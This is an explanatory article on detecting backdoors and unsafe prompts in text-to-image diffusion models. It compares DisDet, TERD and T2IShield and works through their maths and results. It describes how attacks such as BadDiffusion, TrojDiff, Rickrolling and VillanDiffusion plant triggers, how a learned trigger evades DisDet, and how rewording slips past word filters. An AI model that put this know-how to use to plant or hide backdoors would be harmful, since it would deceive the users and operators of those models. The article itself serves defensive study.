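# Detecting triggers and unsafe concepts in text-to-image prompts: DisDet, T2IShield and related detectors, and what rewording does to them

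## The two meanings of "trigger" and where a detector can look

Text-to-image models turn a written prompt into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in repeated passes until an image remains. These models can produce pictures that their operators or users do not want, so researchers have built detectors that try to stop such a picture before the model finishes it. Some detectors inspect the prompt, while others inspect numbers inside the model or the starting noise.

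The word "trigger" has two meanings in this research. In work on tampered models, a planted trigger is a word, phrase, sentence structure or noise pattern that makes the model produce an image the attacker chose. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the model behaves normally without the trigger. In work on content safety, a "trigger" is a word or idea in a prompt that leads an untampered model to draw nudity, gore or other forbidden content. That content is more clearly called an unsafe concept, whether the prompt asks for it openly or indirectly. A detector for planted triggers searches for signs of tampering, so there is little reason to expect it to flag a plain request for gore.

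### From prompt to picture

Researchers have tested many of these detectors on Stable Diffusion, an openly released model. Its design goes back to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues' *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, follows a harmless prompt, "A picture of a puppy", through the text side of version 1.4. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 entries; "puppy" is number 6829. It then puts a marker at each end and pads the sequence to 77 tokens. The markers take two places, which leaves 75 for the prompt, and the model discards anything beyond them, as *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025) notes. A filter placed in front of the model may therefore read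 words that never affect the image.

The tokens then go to the text encoder, here a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. The encoder looks up 768 numbers for each token, adds 768 more that mark its position, and runs the sum through a series of layers that adjust each token's numbers according to the tokens before it. The output is the text embedding, a table of 77 rows and 768 columns. The rest of the model receives this table instead of the words. Prompts with different wording but similar embeddings therefore tend to produce similar pictures, which matters for both kinds of trigger.

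On the image side, the model starts with noise, a 4 × 64 × 64 array of random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It works on this compressed form because it holds 48 times fewer numbers than the finished 512 × 512 pixel picture. In each denoising step, a network called a U-Net estimates the noise in the array, and the software subtracts part of that estimate. One Calvin University example uses 30 steps, while many detector experiments use 50.

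The U-Net makes its estimate twice per step, once with the prompt's embedding and once with the embedding of an empty prompt. The software combines the two:

estimate = empty-prompt estimate + *s* × (prompt estimate − empty-prompt estimate)

The number *s*, often 7.5, is the guidance scale. Higher values make the picture follow the prompt more closely, and *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) lets users see this with a slider. In this procedure, called classifier-free guidance, the model computes at every step what difference the prompt makes, and a detector can use that result. After the last step, a decoder expands the array into the picture of the puppy.

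The embedding influences the U-Net through cross-attention. The network computes a query vector for every position in the forming image, and a key and a value for every token. It compares each query with all the keys, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix the values. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the weights as a soft alignment between text and image that determines how strongly each part of the text affects each region. The weights of one token across all positions form a grid, its cross-attention map. In *CoCoNO* (2024), the maps for "cow" and "buffalo" highlight where each animal appears. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a planted trigger's map, by contrast, tends to impose its structure on the maps of the other tokens.

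Newer generators often replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which processes text and image tokens together in the same attention layers. One block of the attention matrix still links image positions to words, as cross-attention does. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Concepts Lie Within?* that many safety techniques that depend on a separate cross-attention module do not carry over well to diffusion transformers.

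### A tampered model or an unsafe request

*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) separates the two problems by what the attacker can change. An attacker who can manipulate training may build a backdoor into a model and distribute it through an open platform such as Hugging Face. An attacker who cannot manipulate training can still write inputs that make an untampered model produce sensitive content.

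In the backdoor case, the attacker is the model's supplier or someone earlier in the supply chain. The attacker can alter the text encoder or the U-Net, and chooses both the trigger and the image it produces. The defender is typically the person who downloaded the altered model. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender does not know whether a backdoor exists but has the model's parameters and may repair them. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same assumption and gives the defender a limited supply of harmless prompts from which to learn what normal generation looks like. The triggers in its tests include an invisible character, a look-alike letter from another alphabet, an ordinary two-word phrase and a whole sentence.

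Ordinary phrases matter as triggers because an innocent user may type one and become the victim. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that inserts a McDonald's logo whenever a prompt contains "delicious burger", even if the requested scene has nothing to do with the company. Other backdoors involve no prompt. In the attacks that *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) aims to detect, the attacker blends a pattern into the starting noise, and the tampered model responds to that pattern.

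With an unsafe request, the attacker is now the user, and the defender runs the service. Zhang and colleagues specify that the attacker can submit prompts, look at the images and try again, but cannot change the model's parameters, interfere with the defence or break into the machine it runs on. The defender controls the whole generation process and decides what counts as unsafe, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a matter of each operator's policy. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) use seven categories in *SafeGuider*: pornography, violence, hate speech, harassment, self-harm, shocking content and illegal activities. They also point out that some unsafe images result from carelessly written prompts, without ill intent.

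Rewording a prompt, meaning changing its text while keeping the image it asks for, has nearly opposite effects on planted triggers and unsafe requests. A planted trigger works somewhat like a password. The attacker has tied it to a particular image, which need not have anything to do with the trigger's ordinary meaning. If the defender rewords the prompt, the trigger may disappear while the user still gets the image they asked for. In an unsafe request, the requested image is itself the problem, and a successful rewording preserves it. Here the attacker does the rewording, to get past a filter that recognises only certain phrasings. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the common failure of word lists. Zhang and colleagues describe a harder variant, in which a prompt conveys the unsafe idea through several words that are each ambiguous and become risky only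 in combination.

This contrast doesn't always hold, particularly for backdoors. Chew and colleagues found that a backdoor can also respond to phrases close to the trigger in the text encoder's embedding space, so a synonym can still produce the attacker's image. A rewrite then has to move further from the original wording, which makes it harder to preserve the picture the user wanted. When the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, rewording the prompt cannot remove it.

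### Four places to inspect

A detector that acts before the image is complete can use four sources of information, which differ in how much access to the model the defender needs.

| Place | What the defender needs | Earliest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The prompt alone | Before the text encoder runs |
| Starting noise | The noise array, and samples of clean noise for comparison | Before the first denoising step |
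| Text embedding | The text encoder's output | Before the first denoising step |
| Early denoising steps | A running model with readable internal values | After the first few steps |

Prompt filters are the easiest detectors to install because they work even in front of a closed model that the defender can reach only over the internet. Midjourney, a commercial image service, blocks prompts that contain certain words, according to Liu and colleagues. Other services check prompts with a large language model, which takes more computation. Both kinds of filter check the words of the prompt without access to what the generator does with them.

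A detector can look at the text embedding that guides the image. *InGuard* (2026) runs its classifier on this embedding, so the prompt doesn't have to be encoded twice. Latent Guard and SafeGuider also work at this stage, and refusing a prompt here avoids all the denoising computation. The defender needs access to the text encoder but not to the U-Net. Detection at this stage is less reliable for planted triggers, because the attacker may have tampered with the encoder.

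A detector can inspect the starting noise without needing the prompt or the model's weights. This helps only if the attacker has put a trigger there, and Wang and colleagues note that backdoor attacks on text-to-image models generally put the trigger in the text instead. DisDet therefore misses these attacks, despite near-perfect results on the ones it was designed to detect.

The most demanding option is to start generating the image and monitor the denoising steps. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) records the difference between the prompted and unprompted passes at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. Its detector makes one decision after step 15, so a refusal saves the remaining 35 steps. The method leaves the generator unchanged, but the defender has to fit a separate detector for each generator and each unsafe concept. The original T2IShield averages attention maps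 over all 50 steps, by which time the model has done nearly all the computation needed to make the picture. It requires full access to the weights, but that access also lets a defender who finds a planted trigger edit the model to disable it.

Operators can also check the finished image. This check does not depend on the prompt's wording, but it happens only after the model has used the computing time that an earlier refusal would have saved.

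### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 prompts, 100 unsafe and 900 harmless. It flags 80 unsafe prompts and 45 harmless ones.

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad inputs that the detector flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are bad: 80 out of 125, or 64%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 71%.
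- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector wrongly flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.

Suppose 20 of 100 unsafe prompts get past the detector, and the generator turns 15 of those into the picture the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is then 15%. This rate depends on the generator as well as the detector, so it can fall even when the detector has not improved. For backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the planted trigger that produce the attacker's image.

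Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of inputs. If the same detector had been tested on 900 unsafe and 900 harmless prompts, with the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would have been 94% and its F1 score about 86%. This matters for T2IShield, which Wang and colleagues tested on 3,000 prompts with triggers and 3,000 without, a far higher share of attacks than most users are likely to see.

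Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which to refuse. A lower threshold catches more bad inputs but also blocks more harmless ones. In their study of early denoising steps, Li and colleagues compared detectors' recall under the same false positive limit of 5%, setting each threshold to flag at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts.

Attack success rates also depend on who or what decides whether an image shows what the attacker wanted. Chew and colleagues used two automated judges, CLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one test, with the same trigger and defence, the attack success rate was 55% with CLIP as the judge and 28% with GPT-4o.

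## Checking the starting noise: DisDet

DisDet inspects only the starting noise. Sui and colleagues proposed it in February 2024 as a defense against two earlier attacks, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff. Both attacks target unconditional diffusion models, which turn noise into an image without a text prompt. For example, a model trained on photographs of faces produces a new face from each new array of noise.

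### How the attacks mark the noise

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to real images until only noise is left. The attacker also trains the model to reverse a second process, which gradually turns a target image into noise with a pattern mixed into it. The tampered model then generates ordinary images from ordinary noise, but generates the target image when the starting noise contains the pattern.

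Chou, Chen and Ho introduced BadDiffusion in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022). They consider a user who downloads a model and checks its image quality before relying on it. In their example, a face generator produces a picture of a cat whenever the starting noise contains a pair of eyeglasses.

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, blended a picture of Hello Kitty into the starting noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, the backdoored model produced horses from the marked noise 90.1% of the time. Its images from clean noise were almost as good as those from an untampered model with the same amount of extra training. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, was 4.74 for the backdoored model and 4.60 for the untampered one. A quality check after download would therefore be unlikely to reveal the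 backdoor.

TrojDiff computes the marked noise as follows:

*x* = (1 − γ)δ + γε

Here δ is the trigger picture, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, ε is clean noise, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the noise. Each value in clean noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In marked noise, the mean at each position is (1 − γ)δ and the variance is γ². Chen and colleagues used γ = 0.6, which reduces the variance to 0.36.

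BadDiffusion doesn't quite fit this formula, which Sui and colleagues present as the general case. Chou and colleagues add the pattern to full-strength noise, so the mean equals the trigger and the variance stays at 1. The two attacks also phase in the trigger differently during training, as Truong and colleagues explain in their survey, but this doesn't affect a detector that examines only the starting noise.

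Both attacks work only if someone gives the model marked noise, so an operator who generates the noise with trusted software prevents them. The check is therefore useful mainly when the noise comes from another source, such as a user or code supplied with the model.

### The score and its threshold

DisDet compares the values in a starting array with those in clean noise:

1. The defender draws a set of clean noise arrays, sorts their values into a histogram with 50 bins, and converts the counts into proportions.
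2. The detector makes the same kind of histogram for the incoming array.
3. It computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two histograms. Sui and colleagues call the result the Poisoned Distribution Discrepancy score.
4. The defender scores many clean arrays in the same way and sets the threshold at their mean score plus three standard deviations.
5. The detector flags any array that scores at or above the threshold.

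KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If *P*(*i*) is the proportion of the incoming values in bin *i*, and *Q*(*i*) is the proportion for clean noise, then

KL(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) ln[*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)]

The sum over all the bins is zero when the histograms are identical and positive otherwise. A bin that holds 10% of the incoming values but only 5% of clean values adds 0.10 × ln 2, or about 0.07. Bins where the incoming array has too few values subtract from the sum, but never enough to make it negative.

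A toy case shows what the score responds to. Suppose the trigger is a plain picture in which every pixel has the value 0.5, and γ is 0.6. The marked noise then has mean 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and variance 0.36. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the continuous KL divergence from clean noise is

½(σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²) = ½(0.36 + 0.04 − 1 + 1.02) ≈ 0.21

Of the 0.21 divergence, 0.02 comes from the shift in the mean and 0.19 from the reduced variance, because blending weakens the noise. A uniform mid-grey picture, with the value 0 everywhere, would therefore be almost as easy to detect. Published scores may differ from 0.21 because a real picture's varied pixel values widen the spread again, and because the detector sorts a limited number of values into bins. With BadDiffusion's own formula, the noise keeps its full variance, so any divergence has to come from the values in the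 pattern.

### Results on fixed triggers

Sui and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 and on 64 × 64 pixel images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They used TrojDiff's Hello Kitty picture and BadDiffusion's eyeglasses as fixed triggers. They also tested a trigger they had optimised themselves to pass the detector.

| Starting noise | Mean score, CIFAR-10 | Mean score, CelebA | Share that passes |
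|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.031 | 0.007 | 99.8% |
| TrojDiff | 0.183 | 0.165 | 0% |
| BadDiffusion | 0.269 | 0.260 | 0% |
| Learned trigger | 0.025 | 0.007 | 99.9% and 99.8% |
| *Threshold* | *0.067* | *0.016* | |

The thresholds are calculated from the clean scores. On CIFAR-10, these scores have a standard deviation of 0.012, so the threshold is 0.031 + 3 × 0.012 = 0.067. The CelebA threshold is lower, probably because each array holds 12,288 values instead of 3,072. A histogram of more values is smoother, so two samples of clean noise differ less by chance.

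DisDet detected 100% of the fixed triggers while wrongly flagging about 2 in 1,000 clean arrays. TrojDiff's scores on CIFAR-10 averaged almost ten of their own standard deviations above the threshold. Without the detector, TrojDiff's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 90.1% when the target was any horse and 100% when it was one particular picture of Mickey Mouse. With the detector, both rates fell to zero because the model never received the marked noise, though the backdoor remained in the model.

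These results cover two conspicuous patterns and small images. They also use TrojDiff's usual setting, γ = 0.6. A higher γ makes the trigger fainter, which would make it harder to detect. When Chen and colleagues raised γ to 0.9, their attack still succeeded 83.4% of the time on one type of model. In the toy case, raising γ to 0.9 would cut the divergence from 0.21 to about 0.01, well below the CIFAR-10 threshold even after allowing for the score clean noise gets by chance.

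### The trigger that passes

The learned trigger is much stronger evidence against the detector, because it evaded DisDet while the attack remained nearly as effective. With the detector running, the tampered CIFAR-10 model still produced the attacker's target for 82.0% of marked inputs when the target was horses and 99.9% when it was the Mickey Mouse picture. On CelebA, the rates were 85.9% for a particular type of face and 99.8% for the Mickey Mouse picture. Images from clean noise remained about as good as those from an untampered model.

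A different threshold would not solve the problem. On CIFAR-10 the learned trigger's average score was below that of clean noise, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also reject most clean inputs.

DisDet's weakness is that its histogram pools all the values in the array and discards their positions. Shuffling the values of a marked array at random leaves its score unchanged, even though it destroys the picture inside. The tampered model, however, responds to the arrangement of the values. A trigger can therefore have a distinctive arrangement that DisDet cannot detect, because its values combined with the noise have the same overall distribution as clean noise.

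If an attacker used the same trigger many times, averaging the marked arrays position by position would gradually reveal it, because clean noise averages to zero. DisDet scores each array separately, so it cannot use this repetition.

### TERD: reconstructing the trigger first

*TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) recovers the pattern from the model itself. The defender has the model but does not know the trigger, the target image or the exact formula used in the attack. Near the start of generation, the array is almost entirely noise and trigger, and the target image has very little influence, so the defender can substitute random values for the unknown target.

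The search starts from a random guess, *r*. Software adds *r* to two different noise samples, runs the model on both, and measures its error in predicting each sample's noise. If *r* is the true trigger, it shifts both errors by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels the shift. The software adjusts *r* to make the remaining difference small, with an extra term that penalizes values of *r* near zero. After 3,000 rounds, it refines the estimate for another 1,000, using the image that the model generates from *r* in place of the random values.

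Once it has *r*, TERD computes how probable an incoming array is under two normal distributions. The first is the distribution of clean noise, and the second has mean *r* and a variance that depends on the attack. TERD flags the array if it is more probable under the second. For BadDiffusion, both variances are 1, so TERD flags the array if it is closer to *r* than to an array of zeros. The result depends on the position of each value, so shuffling the values would change it.

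Mo and colleagues tested TERD on BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, which extends BadDiffusion to other kinds of diffusion model. TERD detected every marked input and wrongly flagged no clean ones, with rates calculated over 50,000 noise samples. The reconstructed trigger didn't have to be exact. Reconstruction on CIFAR-10 took 11 to 25 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor, less than 1% of the time needed to train the model, and each check then took under 0.003 seconds. TERD needs access to the model's internals. Mo and colleagues compared it with Elijah, an earlier defence that also reconstructs triggers, so their results don't show how much TERD improves on DisDet.

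Mo and colleagues also tried weakening the triggers to bring marked noise closer to clean noise. TERD performed worse when they cut TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its strength, but the attack then badly damaged the model's ordinary images, and a user would probably notice the damage.

Later work found more serious problems with the reconstruction. In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) tested TERD's second function, which decides whether a model contains a backdoor by measuring how far the reconstructed trigger's distribution is from clean noise. They used 200 backdoored and 100 clean models. With the attacks' default triggers, TERD identified 89% to 96% of the backdoored models. With harder patterns, such as warning signs and a large stop sign, its recall fell to 12% for BadDiffusion, 65% for TrojDiff and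 6% for VillanDiffusion. Truong and Le's own method, PureDiffusion, reached 93%, 98% and 76% on the same patterns.

Those figures come from the developers of a rival method, and they concern models, not individual noise arrays. They still cast doubt on TERD's perfect input scores, because both tests depend on the same reconstruction. In one experiment with the large stop sign, the trigger that TERD recovered never made the model produce the target image, so an input check based on that trigger would be unreliable.

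Truong and Le also constrained some triggers to resemble clean noise, which is similar to the evasion that defeated DisDet. When they judged a model only by the distribution of its reconstructed trigger, an approach they took from TERD, recall was 24%. Recall rose to 97% when they also generated several images with the reconstructed trigger and checked whether the images were suspiciously alike. DisDet needs only samples of clean noise as Sui and colleagues describe it, although Truong and Le say it needs a set of candidate triggers.

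The trigger in a newer attack, *BadRSSD* (2026), acts like a small, unstructured change across the whole input, whereas TERD is designed to reconstruct fixed, structured patterns. The trigger's effect appears mainly in a compressed representation of the image and in later denoising steps. The paper reports that TERD fails against this attack.

### Why a text trigger leaves the noise unchanged

DisDet misses triggers in the prompt because the prompt and the noise enter the model separately. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, represents the finished image as *M*(*y*, ε), where *M* is the model, *y* is the prompt and ε is the starting noise. Its general formula for training a backdoor has one term for triggers in *y* and another for triggers in ε. The noise term has a weight of zero for three well-known attacks on text-to-image models,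 RickRolling, BadT2I and EvilEdit. VillanDiffusion can put its trigger in either input.

In a text-only attack, the trigger changes the text embedding but not how the generator draws its starting noise. DisDet would therefore flag that noise about as often as any other clean noise, roughly 2 times in 1,000, whatever the prompt contains.

TERD's input check also misses text triggers. Mo and colleagues deliberately left them out, arguing that defenders can easily handle them by cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the input. That seems optimistic, since a human reader would miss an invisible character used as a trigger. Lin and colleagues therefore use TERD only against marked noise, and use other defences, including T2IShield, against text triggers.

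## Checking the attention maps: T2IShield

A trigger in the prompt can alter the cross-attention maps that form while the model generates the image, though it leaves the starting noise unchanged. T2IShield checks the maps for this change. Wang and colleagues presented the defence at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. It flags suspicious prompts, finds the trigger in each flagged prompt, and then edits the model so that the trigger stops working.

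### The two attacks it was built for

Wang and colleagues tested T2IShield on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that they had tampered with using two attacks. Rickrolling changes the text encoder, while VillanDiffusion changes the image network and leaves the text encoder unchanged.

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) plants a backdoor in the text encoder that look-alike characters trigger. A Latin o and a Cyrillic o look the same on screen but have different character codes, so the encoder receives different tokens. In one example, changing an o to its Cyrillic look-alike in a prompt for boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley. The attack is named after an internet prank in which one of Astley's music videos appears unexpectedly.

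The attacker trains a copy of the encoder to produce nearly the same embeddings as the original for ordinary prompts. If a prompt contains the trigger, the copy should instead produce the embedding of a different prompt that the attacker has chosen. The rest of the image generator needs no changes. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor, and an encoder with 32 backdoors lost only a little accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a variant, the trigger only adds an attribute, such as a black-and-white style, and the picture still shows the scene the user asked for.

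Struppek and colleagues suggested that a scan for non-Latin characters could catch look-alike letters, but they expected it to miss triggers such as emojis and acronyms. They thought monitoring activity inside the model was a promising alternative, and T2IShield takes that approach.

In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) showed that an attacker can plant a text trigger without changing the text encoder. They trained a LoRA, a small set of weights added to a large model, to change how the image network responds to captions. The modified model draws normal pictures from normal captions, but draws a picture chosen by the attacker when the caption contains a trigger such as "mignneko" or "anonymous".

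Because the encoder stays fixed, the trigger has to shift the caption's embedding far enough for the image network to respond differently to captions with and without it. The word "anonymous" shifted the embeddings enough in captions of celebrity faces, but it barely changed them in a set of Pokémon captions, and the backdoor worked badly there. When the embeddings are that close, the model tends to produce the attacker's picture about as often without the trigger as with it, which would expose the backdoor.

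### What the trigger does to the maps

At denoising step *t*, the model computes its cross-attention weights as

*M*ₜ = softmax(*Q*ₜ*K*ᵀ / √*d*)

Here *Q*ₜ holds the queries from the image positions, *K* holds the keys from the tokens, and *d* is the length of each vector. Dividing by √*d* stops the products from growing with that length, and the softmax makes the weights at each position add up to one. T2IShield takes each token's map, *M*ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, and averages it over all 50 steps:

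*M*⁽ⁱ⁾ = (1/50) Σ *M*ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

The result is one map for each token *i*. In later experiments with the same detector, Wang and colleagues used maps of 16 × 16 positions, or 256 values per token.

In an untampered model, these maps largely determine where things go in the picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) showed this by copying the maps from one generation into another with a different prompt, and the second picture kept the layout of the first.

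Wang and colleagues compared the attention maps for the prompt "blonde man with glasses near beach" with and without a trigger. Without a trigger, each word's map was closely related to the word's meaning, but with one, the other words' maps took on the same structure as the trigger's map. They call this the assimilation phenomenon. They argue that the trigger can produce the attacker's picture only by suppressing what the other words would contribute.

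The effect was stronger for Rickrolling, where the maps became alike in both shape and intensity. With VillanDiffusion, the maps also matched in shape, but their intensity still varied from word to word, so they looked more like those of a harmless prompt.

If the explanation is right, the sign should be weaker for a backdoor that changes only the style of a picture or swaps one object in it. Such a picture still shows most of what the user asked for, so the trigger has less to suppress. T2IShield did perform much worse on several attacks published later.

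### Measuring how far apart the maps are

The first of T2IShield's two tests, Frobenius norm threshold truncation, measures how much the maps in a prompt differ from one another. It computes the average of all the maps, position by position, and then each map's distance from that average:

*F* = (1/*L*) Σ ‖*M*⁽ⁱ⁾ − *M̄*‖

*L* is the number of tokens and *M̄* is the average map. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values in a grid. A low *F* means the maps are alike, and the test flags any prompt with *F* below 2.5.

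This toy example uses three words and an image with four positions. The remaining attention at each position goes to the markers and padding around the prompt.

| Case | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0 | 0.49 |
| Trigger, equal intensity | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Trigger, unequal intensity | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.13 |

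In the harmless prompt, each word attends to its own position, and the average map is 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0. The first word's map differs from the average by 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and 0, so its distance is √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.49. The other two words have the same distance by symmetry. In the second row, which resembles Rickrolling, all three maps are identical, so every distance is zero. In the third, which resembles VillanDiffusion, the words attend to the same position with different intensity. The average at that position is 0.2, the distances are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and *F* rises to 0.13, closer to the harmless prompt's value.

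The cut-off of 2.5 depends on the size and scale of the real maps, so it doesn't apply to such tiny ones. Wang and colleagues chose it because it gave the best average F1 score over the two attacks. The scores of harmless and triggered prompts overlapped considerably, mostly because of VillanDiffusion. A harmless prompt could also score low if all its words describe a single object, since their maps would highlight much the same region.

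### Comparing how the maps vary together

*F* reduces a whole set of maps to one number. The second test, covariance discriminant analysis, keeps more of the structure:

1. The detector writes out each token's map as a long list of values.
2. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to shorten each list to 20 numbers.
3. It computes the covariance matrix of these numbers across the tokens.
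4. It takes the logarithm of the matrix.
5. A linear classifier decides whether the result looks more like a harmless prompt or a triggered one.

If *s*ᵢ is the shortened list for token *i* and *s̄* is the average list, the covariance matrix is

*C* = 1/(*L* − 1) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)ᵀ

This is a 20 × 20 table. Its diagonal shows how much each of the 20 numbers varies from token to token, and the other entries show which numbers rise and fall together. The table is the same size whatever the prompt's length, so the classifier can compare long prompts with short ones.

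The logarithm is there because covariance matrices don't behave like ordinary lists of numbers. Subtracting one from another can give a negative variance, for instance, which is impossible. The detector therefore splits the matrix into a set of perpendicular directions, *U*, and the variance along each of them, Σ, so that *C* = *U*Σ*U*ᵀ. It takes the logarithm of the variances only:

log *C* = *U* log(Σ) *U*ᵀ

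Taking the natural logarithm turns variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 into 0, −2.3 and −4.6. Each tenfold drop lowers the value by the same amount, and a linear classifier can work with the result.

The classifier uses linear discriminant analysis, which learns a weighted sum of the entries that puts harmless and triggered prompts as far apart as possible while keeping each group close together. Training it requires labelled examples of both groups. Someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model has no examples of its trigger, so they would have to plant backdoors in other models, train the classifier on those, and hope it recognises the unknown trigger.

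### Results on triggers the tests had not seen

To imitate that situation, Wang and colleagues set up both tests with 3,000 triggered and 3,000 harmless prompts, then scored them on another 3,000 of each. The triggered prompts in the second set used eight new triggers, linked to different target images. The harmless prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users.

| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
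|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Frobenius norm | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

Averaged over the two attacks, F1 was 86.5% for the Frobenius test and 88.9% for the covariance test. The covariance test missed more Rickrolling prompts, while the Frobenius test raised far more false alarms on VillanDiffusion.

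Those false alarms are more frequent than a reader might infer from the 66.1% precision. If half the prompts in the VillanDiffusion test were harmless, as in the test set as a whole, the detector would have flagged about half of the harmless prompts, and the covariance test about 23%. With Rickrolling, the rates would be about 8% and 3%. Precision would be lower still in ordinary use, where triggers are rare.

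*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports much lower rates for an untampered model, 11.4% for the Frobenius test and 5.4% for the covariance test. One possible reason is that VillanDiffusion's training also changes the maps of harmless prompts. The prompts and the base model also differed, so the comparison is rough. But even at these lower rates, using either test would stop at least one prompt in twenty on a model with no backdoor.

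Both tests are fast once the maps exist. On an Nvidia RTX 4090 processor, the Frobenius test took 9.4 milliseconds per prompt and the covariance test took 11.7. Producing the maps takes much longer, because the model has to run all 50 denoising steps first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, included that time and measured about 3.2 seconds per prompt for either test.

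### From one attack to the other

New triggers are a fairly mild challenge if they come from a familiar attack, so Wang and colleagues also set up each test with examples of only one attack and scored it on both attacks. The table below gives precision, recall and F1 in per cent.

| Test | Examples from | Scored on Rickrolling | Scored on VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | Rickrolling | 99.7 / 93.8 / 96.7 | 86.4 / 71.0 / 77.5 |
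| Frobenius norm | VillanDiffusion | 91.4 / 98.3 / 94.7 | 63.3 / 98.2 / 76.9 |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.1 / 88.5 / 93.0 | 75.9 / 83.8 / 79.0 |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 98.9 / 67.6 / 79.7 | 74.9 / 90.0 / 81.5 |

The Frobenius test has only a threshold to adjust, and its F1 scores hardly depend on which attack supplied the examples. But thresholds with similar F1 scores can produce very different errors, which would matter a great deal to an operator. On VillanDiffusion, the thresholds from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion had F1 scores less than a point apart, but the Rickrolling threshold missed 29% of triggered prompts, while the VillanDiffusion threshold missed under 2%. Again assuming that half the prompts were harmless, the Rickrolling threshold would have flagged about 11% of the harmless prompts, and the VillanDiffusion threshold about 57%.

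The covariance test depends more on its training examples. After training on VillanDiffusion alone, it missed about a third of Rickrolling prompts. Wang and colleagues call the transfer results promising for both tests, which is fair, but the results cover only two attacks on one base model. Their code release contains three models with Rickrolling backdoors and eight with VillanDiffusion backdoors.

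Later experiments on the same attacks mostly support the original results. On Rickrolling, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained F1 scores of 96.9% with the Frobenius test and 97.6% with the covariance test. On VillanDiffusion, the scores were 80.0% and 88.0%. They first removed prompts on which the attack failed, which probably made detection a little easier.

In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put triggers in half of 1,000 image captions. They measured each test's area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless one. On Rickrolling, the covariance and Frobenius tests both reached 99.9%. On VillanDiffusion, the covariance test reached 96.1%, but the Frobenius test reached only 73.3%.

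Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. In the same experiment, the Frobenius test classified only 85.7% of the Rickrolling prompts correctly, even though its scores separated the two groups almost perfectly. The cut-off was evidently wrong for these captions, so a defender would need to recalibrate it for the kind of prompts their users write.

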